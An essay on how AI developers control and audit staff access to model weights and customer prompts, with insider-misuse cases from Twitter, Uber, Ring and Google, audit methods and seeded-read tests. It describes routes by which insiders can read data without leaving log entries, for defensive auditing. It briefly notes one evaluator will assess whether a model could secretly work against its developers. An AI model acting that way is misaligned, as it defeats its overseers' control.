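*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting internal models, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry for models that could substitute for scarce weapons expertise or automate AI research. Anthropic's ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3, and the difference matters most for staff access. SL3 is meant to protect against insiders, while ASL-3 does not cover insiders who can reach the weights. A company that stopped outside criminal groups could therefore still fall short of SL3 if it did not address those insiders.

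Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's scale to recommend a security level for each dangerous capability, from SL2 for models that could help low-skilled attackers to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These levels were targets, so they don't show how many employees can copy a Gemini model today.

OpenAI's 2024 account of its research systems is closer to Anthropic's. OpenAI said it required approval from several people for access to stored weights and that its research network could send data only to approved internet addresses. An address list stops a thief from sending even one gigabyte to an unknown server, but it doesn't stop a large transfer to an approved one, so a developer would also want a volume limit. That year OpenAI also called for AI processors that could decrypt weights only after proving their identity, which would build the attested arrangement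 into the chip.

Both descriptions are more than a year old, and neither company should get credit in late 2026 for a control it described then unless there is evidence that the control still operates. The same applies to Anthropic's 2025 report, except that Anthropic has since described the main controls again.

### Models fine-tuned for a customer

Some weights partly belong to a customer. If the bank fine-tunes a hosted model by training it further on its own contracts, the new weights may retain passages from those contracts. A developer employee who copied the weights could try to extract the text.

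Whose key protects a fine-tuned model depends on the provider. At OpenAI and Microsoft, the effects of revoking the customer's key show that it controls the stored weights, although models already deployed at Microsoft keep running. Amazon lets Bedrock customers encrypt a custom model under their own key. Anthropic's June list of what the customer's key covers does not account for fine-tuned weights. Few of its customers are affected, since Anthropic said in February that fine-tuned models were generally used on a small scale and that Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most capable model available for fine-tuning.

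Even if the customer holds the key to the weights, it has less control over them than over a stored prompt. The provider has to load the model to answer the customer's questions, and a busy model may stay loaded for weeks on a single decryption. The key log would then contain one entry for the whole period.

Limits on outbound data also help the bank less than they help the developer. Providers often store a fine-tuned model as a small set of adjustments to the base model. If the adjustments fill 200 megabytes, the thief who needed 200 days for the full weights could send them out in about an hour at the same rate. The adjustments only work with the base model, but an insider at the provider has it.

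### What an outsider can check today

Anyone can read the developers' lists of controls and compare editions, which is how the changes in Anthropic's insider definition and redactions came to light. Anthropic also holds certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which show that an auditor examined parts of its security programme. Nobody outside the developers gets an access log for the weights, a key they can withdraw, or a measurement that covers every machine with a copy of the weights.

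This makes negative statements about weights hard to test. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies misused an API key and reached an unreleased Claude model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, nobody took weights in that incident. This is plausible, because an API key lets its holder use a model without giving access to the weights file. But the statement comes from Anthropic's own report, and outsiders have no record to check it against. Stolen weights appearing on the internet would show that a control had failed, but their absence proves little, since a competent thief would keep them private.

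Developers could publish more without helping a thief, such as the number of access requests each quarter, how many of them the second person refused, how many people used an emergency bypass, and whether the outbound limits apply at every cloud host. The most useful figure would be the number of people who can request access to the weights, because Anthropic does not claim it could stop these people.

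## Recorded cases of staff misuse and what the logs showed

Few cases of staff misuse have been made public in enough detail to compare what an employee did with what the employer recorded. No court or regulator appears to have published such a case about an AI developer's staff reading customers' prompts, so the best evidence comes from other companies that hold private data about many people.

Two Twitter employees looked up accounts that interested the Saudi government in 2014 and 2015. *Criminal Complaint* (Wu, 2019) sets out the FBI's evidence against both. A jury convicted one of them, Ahmad Abouammo, and the US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026) reprints two later rulings in his case. The other, Ali Alzabarah, left for Saudi Arabia, so no court has tested the charges against him. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought complaints against Uber, the ride-hailing company, and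 Ring, which sells home cameras. Both settled, so the details remain allegations. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets.

| Person | Access | What the records contained | Who noticed | Time before the employer acted | Extent established later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abouammo, Twitter | A lookup tool he had for his job | The date of each lookup and the account | Twitter, apparently while investigating Alzabarah | About a year | The lookups, but not what he passed on |
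| Alzabarah, Twitter | The same tool, which his job didn't require | Lookups of more than 6,000 users | Someone who warned Twitter, according to the New York Times | About six months | The lookups, and strong signs of what he passed on |
| Unnamed employee, Ring | Every customer's videos | Enough to count at least 81 women | A colleague | About three months | Only a minimum |
| Ding, Google | Confidential files on AI hardware and software | His uploads from Google's network | Google, after a later upload | About a year and a half | Most of it, from old network records |

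### One account, sixteen days

Twitter's Profile Viewer tool showed employees a user's email address, phone number and network address. Abouammo managed relations with prominent users in the Middle East, and Twitter gave people in his job the tool so they could assess complaints and account verification requests.

In December 2014 Abouammo met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now Saudi Arabia's crown prince. Binasaker gave him a luxury watch and discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. About a week later, Abouammo opened that account in Profile Viewer. He opened it on six more days over the next ten weeks. In February Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name.

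Twitter's log recorded these lookups accurately, but they looked like legitimate work. Binasaker had also complained that a second account was impersonating a Saudi official, and handling such complaints was part of Abouammo's job. If Profile Viewer had required a reason, he could have entered "impersonation complaint", which would have been partly true. A log entry could not show whether the lookups fitted his duties, as his lawyers argued, or whether he had no business need to see users' private details, as the FBI said.

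The defence also pointed out that Profile Viewer displayed the private details whenever someone opened a profile, so a log entry did not prove that Abouammo "actually looked" at them. Google gives a similar warning about its own access log. The trial judge agreed that no direct evidence showed Abouammo passing anything to Binasaker, but he found a significant amount of circumstantial evidence. Most of it came from emails, phone records and bank transfers rather than the log.

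The jury convicted Abouammo on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and acquitted him on five. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had tried one count, over a false invoice, in the wrong district. The Court did not address his other convictions, according to the Star-Telegram.

Alzabarah also opened the @mujtahidd account, on at least nine days between May and October 2015. In less than a year, two employees with different jobs had opened one critic's account on at least 16 days. Someone who reviewed only Abouammo's activity would have found a few lookups by a man whose job included them. A list of everyone who had opened the account would have looked much more suspicious.

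Access logs that customers can see can help expose misuse because each customer receives all the entries about its own data and knows better than the provider who might want to spy on it. A bank negotiating a secret merger would notice if staff read its data on seven separate days, even if each read had a plausible reason. But it could not tell from Anthropic's log whether one employee or seven had read the data.

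### More than 5,000 lookups in a day

Alzabarah should have been much easier to catch, because he was a site reliability engineer, responsible for keeping Twitter running, and had no business reason to open individual accounts. A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah might have kept his access to Profile Viewer from an earlier arrangement.

According to Wu, he began looking up users on 21 May 2015, a week after a brief trip to Washington to meet Saudi contacts. On 14 June he accessed the data of about 5,500 users, possibly with bulk searches. In July he went on leave to Saudi Arabia and continued accessing user data from there. Twitter confronted him around 2 December, 171 days after the mass lookup.

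If Twitter had flagged anyone who opened more than 100 profiles in a day, it would have caught Alzabarah on 14 June, when he opened 55 times that many. Flagging lookups by staff on leave would have caught him in July. Neither check would have caught Abouammo, who opened very few accounts and whose job involved opening them.

A warning, rather than the log, apparently prompted Twitter's investigation. The appeals court's opinion cites a New York Times report that someone told Twitter in late 2015 that Saudi operatives were grooming an employee. Once Twitter knew whom to investigate, the log supplied dates and account names. Around 11 December, Twitter alerted the affected users that state-sponsored actors might have targeted them. Alzabarah had already left by then. He boarded a flight the morning after he told Twitter that he had looked at the data out of curiosity.

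Uber made a promise about monitoring like those AI developers make now. In November 2014, after press reports that employees could follow individual passengers' journeys, it announced that data security specialists were closely monitoring and auditing access to accounts "on an ongoing basis".

The FTC's *Complaint* says Uber built an automated monitoring system in December 2014 but did not design or staff it to handle thousands of employees and temporary workers. Uber abandoned the system around August 2015 and began developing another. From then until May 2016, it failed to follow up promptly on automated alerts about possible misuse. For roughly the first six months of that period, it monitored access only to the accounts of a few high-profile insiders, such as executives. It checked access to other accounts only when an employee reported a colleague.

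Automation did not solve Uber's problem because somebody still had to deal with the alerts. If 5,000 employees at a hypothetical company have access to customer data, and each triggers a false alarm once every 50 working days, the company gets 100 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, they take 25 hours to check, which is more than three people's full-time work. A company that doesn't hire those people will soon have a backlog.

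Anthropic's plan to have AI systems search its internal logs could reduce this work, since software can discard obvious false alarms. People would still need to investigate the rest, and a customer cannot tell from a description of the software whether anyone does. The number of alerts per year and the typical time to close one would be better evidence than the existence of the system.

### Records that identified nobody

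Ring's staff had far more access than they needed. According to the complaint quoted by Good Morning America, before July 2017 every employee and every Ukraine-based contractor could watch and download any customer's videos, which Ring stored without encryption.

One Ring employee used his access to customer videos for about three months to watch thousands of recordings of women in bedrooms and bathrooms, looking for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". A female colleague reported him to a supervisor, who at first dismissed his behaviour as "normal", according to PhillyVoice. Ring eventually fired him. It narrowed staff access in February 2018, after a second employee spied on a co-worker through her camera. CBS News' *Amazon's Ring gave employees "unfettered" access to customer videos, FTC alleges* reports that Ring's settlement with the FTC was $5.8 million.

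The count of 81 women is a minimum and covers only one employee. The FTC also alleged that Ring could not determine how many other employees had viewed videos improperly, because it lacked basic monitoring. Ring did not make the necessary records in 2017, so even a better investigation in 2018 could not have established the number.

Until about September 2014, Uber let all its engineers and programs use the same access key, which gave full control over everything in its cloud storage. Even a perfect log of requests made with that key could not have shown which engineer was responsible. A customer's key log has the same weakness when all of the provider's requests arrive under one service name.

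Poor controls make it harder to measure the damage from a breach, as an outsider's break-in at Uber shows. An engineer had posted a key publicly, and in May 2014 an intruder used it to open a file about Uber's drivers. Uber discovered the break-in four months later and sent letters to 48,949 drivers in February 2015. It learned in May and July 2016, the latter more than two years after the break-in, that the file had exposed about 60,000 more. An employee misusing the same key would probably have been harder to detect, because the requests would have looked normal.

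Twitter may have had a similar gap outside the tool it logged. Peiter Zatko, its head of security from 2020 to 2022, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that all engineers could enter the production systems and that no log recorded who went in or what they did. Abouammo's lawyers requested a new trial based on the complaint. The judge refused, partly because Zatko had joined Twitter years after the events and partly because the defence had already questioned Twitter's witnesses on the same issues.

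If Zatko was right about the later period, even a flawless Profile Viewer log could have missed the people with the most access, because an engineer who could read the database directly would not have needed Profile Viewer. AI providers face the same risk if they log the tool that reviewers use but not the debugging tools on their inference servers.

### False records

According to the indictment, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google office in the United States while Ding was in China. The door system correctly recorded that someone had used the badge, but the entry made it look as if Ding was at work. Google discovered the deception by checking its security cameras.

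When FBI agents visited Abouammo's home in Seattle in 2018, he said that the Saudi money was payment for consulting and went upstairs to fetch an invoice. About half an hour later, he emailed one for $100,000. The file's metadata showed that he had created it while the agents waited downstairs.

In both cases investigators had a second record that the person had not thought to falsify. A provider can test the reason codes in its access log the same way, by checking whether a classifier had flagged the message before the reviewer opened it. It can do this only if it keeps a record of the classifier's flags as well as the reason the reviewer typed.

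### Copies outside the log

An access log normally doesn't record what an employee does with data after viewing it. Twitter's log could not show what Abouammo sent to Binasaker over WhatsApp, an encrypted messaging service, and neither could the FBI, because investigators never recovered the messages.

Investigators had more success with Alzabarah. On 6 June 2015, he accessed four users' accounts within half an hour. About five hours later, Binasaker saved a note in his own email account about the same four users, including one user's network address and last login. Saudi Arabia had officially asked Twitter about that user two days earlier, but the login in the note took place after Twitter had replied, so the FBI inferred that Binasaker had another source. Twitter's log identified who had accessed the accounts, but investigators had to search Binasaker's email to connect that access with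 a disclosure.

Most victims will not be so lucky. If an employee of an AI provider reads the bank's contract and tells a friend about the merger, the log will record the read but not the conversation, and suspicious share trading might be the only sign of the leak.

Access logs are less useful once an employee downloads a file, because the employee can reopen the saved copy any number of times without creating another entry. Until July 2017, Ring had no technical or procedural limits on saving or transferring videos. Someone who downloaded a customer's recordings before then could still have them today, because narrowing access in 2018 didn't affect copies already saved.

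Prosecutors said that over about a year Ding moved confidential material on Google's AI chips and supercomputing systems into new documents and uploaded them to a personal account. The new documents looked less like Google's own files, and Google did not identify the uploads until it searched his past network activity in late 2023. It used those old records to reconstruct much of what he had taken. A developer that keeps network records for only a few months would not be able to do this.

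His case concerned designs and code rather than weights or customers' prompts. So did a 2025 lawsuit in which xAI, the developer of the Grok models, alleged that a former engineer took confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI. Both cases are closer to weight theft than the Twitter and Ring cases are, because each employee already had permission to work with what he allegedly took.

Backups can offer another way around the usual controls. When intruders downloaded 16 of Uber's files in late 2016, nearly all the exposed personal information came from unencrypted database backups, which included about 25.6 million names and email addresses. Uber learned of the theft when one of the attackers wrote to demand money. These were again outsiders, but an insider could have used the same files. Limits on the live database would not have protected this information unless Uber had also applied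 them to its backups.

### A supervisor who could not follow the work

Some companies have a second person watch sensitive work while it happens. In 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used this method for years on the US Defense Department's cloud systems. Engineers in China and elsewhere worked out what a repair required, and supervisors in the United States, called digital escorts, entered the commands for them. The escorts had security clearances, but many lacked the technical knowledge to recognise a harmful command. Microsoft then said it had stopped using engineers in China for this work.

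ProPublica described a risk but did not identify a theft. Still, the arrangement shows that a complete log does not prove effective supervision. The log of such a session could contain an approved request, a supervisor's name and every command, even if the supervisor understood none of the commands.

Two-party authorization for model weights may have the same weakness, because the approver may need to read unfamiliar research code to judge what a requested job will do with the weights.

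### What the known cases leave out

These cases include only misuse that somebody detected and that then became public, so they cannot show how often misuse occurs. Some kinds of misuse are more likely than others to be detected, and some are more likely to become public once detected.

Suppose employees at many companies commit 100 improper accesses, of which 50 are mass lookups of thousands of records and 50 are targeted lookups of only a few. If employers catch 40 per cent of the mass lookups and 4 per cent of the targeted ones, they will find 20 mass lookups and two targeted ones. Someone who knew only about those 22 cases would think mass lookups were ten times as common as targeted ones, when the two were equally common. These figures are invented, but recorded cases probably do underrepresent targeted lookups, which a bank with one valuable secret should fear most.

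The recorded cases may also make logs look less effective than they are. If a log detects misuse on the first day, the company can dismiss the employee quietly, and regulators and courts may never hear of it. Other employees are deterred because they know their access is logged, which leaves no case to record. Misuse that continues for months is more likely to end in a public complaint, so published cases will tend to involve logs that were missing or unread.

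Whether a case becomes public also depends on the company. Uber learned of the 2016 theft while the FTC was investigating the security of the same storage system. It paid the attackers $100,000 and did not tell the FTC for a year.

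## Audits and tests that a customer or auditor can run

A customer that wants to check a provider's controls before anything goes wrong usually starts with an audit the provider has already paid for. The two most common are SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both. These audits give some evidence about staff access, but cannot prove that no employee read a particular contract. Direct tests can come closer to proving this, and a customer can run some of them without the provider's help.

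### What a SOC 2 report covers

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated over a period, usually three to twelve months.

The company under audit sets most of the scope. Its managers describe the system, define its boundary and list the controls. Of the five categories an audit can cover, only security is compulsory, and the managers choose whether to include availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The auditor then judges the controls against the AICPA's published criteria.

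OpenAI's *Security & privacy* lists a SOC 2 audit of the API and the business versions of ChatGPT that covers every category except processing integrity. The audit probably includes the systems that store a bank's prompts. The page doesn't name the clusters where staff train models, so it doesn't show that the audit covered access to weights.

A company can also leave its suppliers' controls out of the report. If a model developer rents machines from Amazon and excludes Amazon's controls, the bank needs Amazon's report as well.

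Auditors test most controls by sampling. Suppose a provider requires a second person to approve each access to customer data, and its staff file 8,000 requests in a year. The auditor might pick 40 and check each for the second approval. If 80 of the 8,000 requests (1 per cent) lacked it, the chance that all 40 in the sample had it would be about 67 per cent (0.99⁴⁰). The auditor would then correctly report that the test found no exceptions.

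The list from which the auditor draws the sample can matter more than the sample's size. An engineer who read the database without filing a request cannot appear in a sample of requests. The auditor might find that engineer by checking each login in the database's own records for a matching request. The auditor's report describes each test, so a buyer can see whether the auditor started from the requests or the logins.

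In a favourable opinion, the auditor typically states that, in all material respects, the controls operated effectively throughout the period and gave reasonable assurance that the company met its commitments. The auditor qualifies the opinion if there is a serious failure, but lists smaller failures as exceptions. A report can contain several exceptions and still have a favourable opinion, so a buyer who reads only the opinion will miss them.

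An auditor who samples 40 of 8,000 access requests and finds an approval for each has good evidence that the provider uses its approval rule. The sample shows little about the other 7,960 requests and nothing about reads made without a request. Some of the approved requests may also have been dishonest. The audit therefore supports the claim that the control operated in the sample, which is much weaker than the claim that no improper access occurred, though a sales team can easily present it as the stronger claim.

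The period a report covers also limits what a customer can conclude from it. A report on the year to 30 June 2026 could not cover Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November. Some companies send a letter stating that nothing important has changed since the period ended, but this is only an assurance from the company's managers.

The AICPA's rules restrict SOC 2 reports to readers who know enough about the system to interpret them, such as customers and their auditors. Because of this restriction, and because the detail would help an attacker, providers usually require a confidentiality agreement. A bank that finds a worrying exception in a report may therefore be unable to tell its own customers about it. A public version, called SOC 3, omits the individual tests and their results.

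### ISO 27001

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that the company assesses its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and reviews whether those controls work. The company also sets the scope here, and it can exclude standard controls if it gives reasons in its statement of applicability.

| | SOC 2 Type II | ISO 27001 |
|---|---|---|
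| Main question | Did the listed controls operate during the period? | Does the company have a working system for managing security risks? |
| Who issues it | An accounting firm | A certification body |
| Time covered | A past period, usually 3 to 12 months | Three years, with a smaller audit each year |
| What a customer can read | Each test and its result, under a confidentiality agreement | A short certificate, and sometimes the statement of applicability |

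The SOC 2 report is more useful than the certificate for a question about staff access because it contains test results. The certificate shows that the company has a process for deciding who should have access, but not how often that process failed.

Scope can also differ between a company's certificates. OpenAI's ISO 27001 certification covers the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, a narrower list than the "ChatGPT business product services" in its SOC 2 examination. OpenAI also lists a Level 1 entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry. The entry's badge is marked "self-assessment", so it is not an outside audit.

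### A test procedure

The steps below use a test workspace that contains only invented text, so nobody has to read a real contract. The order matters because the later tests are hard to interpret without the list of routes from the first step.

| Step | What the customer can do alone | What needs an auditor inside the provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List every access route | Draft a list from public documents and ask the provider to correct it | Trace every account and program that has permission to read the data |
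| 2. Check which routes create access events | Compare the products it uses with the provider's coverage table | Read one test message by each route |
| 3. Compare the records | Compare access events, the key log and its own request records | Compare the access events with the provider's internal records |
| 4. Make seeded reads | Perhaps one or two, through support cases | As many as the statistics require |
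| 5. Revoke a key | Time how long the normal service can still open the data | Try the staff tools and the backups |
| 6. Inspect who can change the logging code | Ask the provider | Examine permissions and recent changes |

An auditor should list the routes to the data by starting from the data rather than from the provider's list of tools. For a database of prompts, the provider's permission system can list every person and program that can read it. The auditor then asks which tool each of them uses and whether that tool creates an event in the access log. This can turn up a forgotten debugging script. The auditor repeats this for server memory, caches and backups.

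Some routes to weights or data will not appear in any permission system, such as a flaw that lets an ordinary employee gain an administrator's rights. People paid to break in are more likely to find these. In 2024 Anthropic had a non-binding plan for outside specialists to simulate attacks, including attacks by insiders. A customer could ask whether any such exercise has included an attempt to read customer data without creating an event in the access log.

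The second step needs only one read per route, because a route that never creates a log event will fail the test the first time. If the provider won't allow a test of some route, the customer should assume that the route isn't logged.

A bank that tests Anthropic's access log can put the test workspace inside its existing organisation. Anthropic enables the log only for whole organisations, so a separate test organisation would need its own approval.

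### Comparing the records

In the third step, the bank compares the access events, the key log and its own record of requests to the model. It should first convert all the times to one time zone and wait at least two business days for late events. If the bank had switched off the Compliance API, it should download the events for that period again. Anthropic continues to record events while the API is off and delivers them once it is back on, so a gap in the bank's copy may be there because the bank switched the API off.

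The lists will never match line by line, because most requests to the model lead to no staff access, and many reads add no entry to the key log because the provider caches keys. The bank therefore looks for combinations of entries that should not occur.

| Mismatch | What it could mean | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A read that the customer knows about has no access event | The tool does not create events, or someone suppressed this one | The event is late; the log does not cover the product; the engineer read a copy that the customer had pasted into a support case |
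| An access event names a message that the customer never recorded | Someone is using the customer's stolen credentials | An application failed to save the identifier; another team at the customer runs its own application |
| An access event concerns a message past its deletion date | The provider kept the message too long | A legal duty or a safety flag extended the period |
| Key requests continue while the customer is idle, with no access events | Someone is reading through a route without a log | Automated safety checks; a test of the key; a forgotten overnight job |
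| An access event comes many hours after the last key request | Staff can read a copy outside the customer's key | The text was in a short-lived store that the key does not cover; the customer's filter hid the key request |
| The reason is an incident, but the customer noticed none | An employee gave a false reason | The provider found the fault first |
| A preservation event has no earlier access event | An access event is missing | Software started the preservation |

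Suppose the bank's feed contains an event for a message that its application never saved. The bank should first ask whether anyone else in the organisation has an API key, since an analyst may have written a separate program that uses the API. If nobody recognises the message, the bank should replace its API credentials that day and ask Anthropic which credential sent the request. The access log is meant to record access by the provider's staff, but it can also help expose an outsider who is using the bank's account.

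The bank would usually follow up a mismatch by asking the provider to explain it. Because the bank can ask about a specific entry and time, a provider with good internal records should be able to answer within days, and a vague answer would be worrying.

Agreement between the lists does not rule out unrecorded access, because the lists would still agree if someone read the weights or data through an unlogged tool that used a cached data key.

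### Seeded reads

A seeded read avoids this problem because the tester knows that the read took place. It works as follows:

1. The bank sends the model a message that contains a random code word, and saves the message identifier.
2. The auditor gives the identifier to an employee of the provider, who opens the message and reports the code word.
3. The auditor notes the time.
4. After two business days, the bank looks for the event in its feed.

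The code word proves that the employee read the message. The people who run the log should not know which messages belong to the test, because they could log those more carefully than the rest.

Let *q* be the share of reads that go unlogged. If each read has the same independent chance of going unlogged, the chance that *n* seeded reads all appear in the feed is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For *q* = 5 per cent and *n* = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 per cent. The test therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of exposing the fault. Smaller faults need many more reads:

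| Share of reads that go unlogged | Seeded reads needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing event |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, the tester needs about 3/*q* reads. At ten minutes each, 59 reads take about ten hours of staff time and 2,995 take about 500 hours. For rare faults, it is more practical for an auditor to compare the access events with the database's own record of every file opened, if the provider keeps one.

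If any event is missing after the deadline, the log is incomplete and the provider has to explain why. If all 59 arrive, the bank can reasonably treat the share of unlogged reads as below 5 per cent, but only for reads like those in the test.

The calculation assumes that events go missing at random, but real faults often follow a pattern. Suppose the system that stores events fails for 8.4 hours every weekend, which is 5 per cent of the week. An auditor who made all 59 reads on a Tuesday morning would find every event and miss the fault. Auditors should spread the reads over nights and weekends, long and short messages, several workspaces, and each team that has access.

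A more serious flaw is that an auditor will naturally make seeded reads through the official review tool. Suppose an administrator can also read prompts with a debugger that never creates a log event. No number of reads through the review tool would reveal this, but a single read through the debugger would.

In the earlier formula for empty logs, *c* was the chance that an improper access leaves an entry. Fifty-nine test reads, all of them logged, support a *c* of at least 95 per cent for the review tool. At 95 per cent, an empty log lowers a 10 per cent suspicion that a reviewer made an improper access to about 0.55 per cent. For the debugger, *c* is still zero, so an empty log does not lower the suspicion.

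A customer cannot order a provider's staff to read a message, but it may be able to get them to read one through a support case. The bank reports a real fault that affects a test message, gives only the message's identifier and asks the engineer to confirm the code word in it. If the engineer does so, an event should appear in the access log. The engineer may instead ask the bank to paste the message into the case, which would leave no staff access to test. The bank should not try to provoke a safety review by sending prompts that look dangerous. It could lose its account, and it would not know whether a person or only a classifier had seen the prompts.

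### Timing a revocation

The basic test of a revocation is to try to open old data after the cached keys expire. OpenAI also lets API customers confirm immediately that it has processed the change by sending a validation request with an administrator's credential.

The bank can learn more by testing during the hour that the service may keep a data key in memory. Suppose it creates one test file two days in advance and another on the morning of the test. It opens only the new file at 10:00, revokes the key at 10:05 and then tries to open both files every five minutes. The old file should fail at once, because its data key is probably no longer in memory. The new file may keep opening until about 11:00. If either still opens at noon, the service has some other way to decrypt it. The refused requests should also appear in the bank's key log.

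This test covers only what the customer's own users can do. An auditor inside the provider would ask one employee to open the same files with the review tool and another to restore them from a backup. Both attempts should fail. If the review tool still works after the normal service has stopped, the provider's staff have a copy or a key that the customer does not control.

OpenAI tells API customers to archive the project after the test and create a new one with a new key. It also warns about a mistake that could have the same effect as the test on a live project. On Amazon's cloud, a customer can register an alias, a label that points to a key. An administrator may point the alias at a new key, thinking that this rotates the key, but this cuts off access to the old data.

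### Who can change the logging code

In the last step, the auditor asks who can change the viewing tool, the service that stores its logs, and the settings that turn logging on. The most useful figure is how many of those people can also read customer content, because any of them could turn logging off, read a message and turn it back on.

The auditor then picks several recent changes to this code and checks that someone other than the author reviewed each one. To confirm that the reviewed code is the code that is running, the auditor can build the program from source and compare the result with the running program. Hardware attestation would let customers repeat that comparison every time they connect.

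An auditor can also test the alarm by arranging for an engineer to switch off event logging on a test system without warning the security team. If nobody notices for three weeks, an insider who did the same could have acted unlogged for as long. The Uber case suggests that how quickly somebody responds to an alarm matters more than whether there is one.

A customer can't do any of this alone, but it can ask how many people have both kinds of access and seek a contract clause that gives it the right to an independent inspection. A large bank may get such a clause, but a small law firm probably won't, so most customers depend on audits that someone else arranges.

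### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

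This is far more access than a SOC 2 auditor normally gets, and it could be very useful for questions about weights. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and evaluators with the risk team's access could presumably read the redacted caveats about weight security. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has also been able to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. This reduces the usual concern about a company choosing its own reviewers.

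It is less clear whether METR's team will see customer data. NDTV says that this data remains off limits to the team. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* instead says that Anthropic can redact it from METR's publications, which suggests that the team might sometimes see it. Either rule would allow a test of the access log, because seeded reads need only invented messages. If evaluators can open real prompts, customers should ask whether those views create access events, since the evaluators work for METR, not Anthropic.

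Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower roles. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report and needs approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture will evaluate and attack models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and that a group of evaluators has opposed such commercial ties in an open letter.

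OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they will assess model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they may see source code, model checkpoints and monitoring systems and talk to engineers. An auditor of staff access would want much the same material, but Apollo will use it to judge whether a model could secretly work against its developers, and METR will concentrate on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

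Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and selects the staff whom Apollo may interview. These terms would hamper an audit of staff access if OpenAI applied them to one, because an auditor trying to list every access route needs to talk to the engineers who know about the routes that OpenAI would find awkward to disclose.

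Apollo's terms, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An auditor who heard from an engineer about an unlogged debugging tool would therefore need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence before reporting it. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. That criticism seems fair, though a restricted assessment by competent people is still useful.

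### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as one page long. The companies agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, who will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

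The controls that phrase refers to monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and keep models from breaking into computer systems. Although the phrase alone could describe an audit of access logs, a company could fulfil the accord without letting an auditor check which employees read prompts or copied weights.

The accord is also voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a common auditor or specify a testing method. Two companies could therefore both report a successful audit after very different tests. The signatories agreed to meet and set standards, so they could later cover staff access in those standards.

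### Illinois and the European Union

On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first US state law to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It applies to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The audits begin in 2028, and a developer that fails to have one faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

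The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers staff access to weights, since employees are internal parties. The auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

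The Act defines "deploy" but not "release", so the meaning of "unreleased model weights" is unclear. It could mean weights that the developer has never published, which would include those behind Claude and ChatGPT. It could also mean the weights of models that are not yet on the market, in which case a developer's obligation would end when the model launched. The first reading makes more sense because a thief gains as much from stealing a model that is already on sale, but a developer with something to hide would argue for the second.

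The auditor also checks the developer's compliance with a framework the developer wrote. Anthropic's current security standard does not cover the threat from insiders who can obtain access to systems that process weights. If its Illinois framework had the same exclusion, an auditor could find full compliance even though one of those insiders could copy the weights.

The state's 72-hour reporting rule also does not cover every theft. Unauthorized access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the rule would not apply if an employee copied and sold a model but nobody was hurt as a result.

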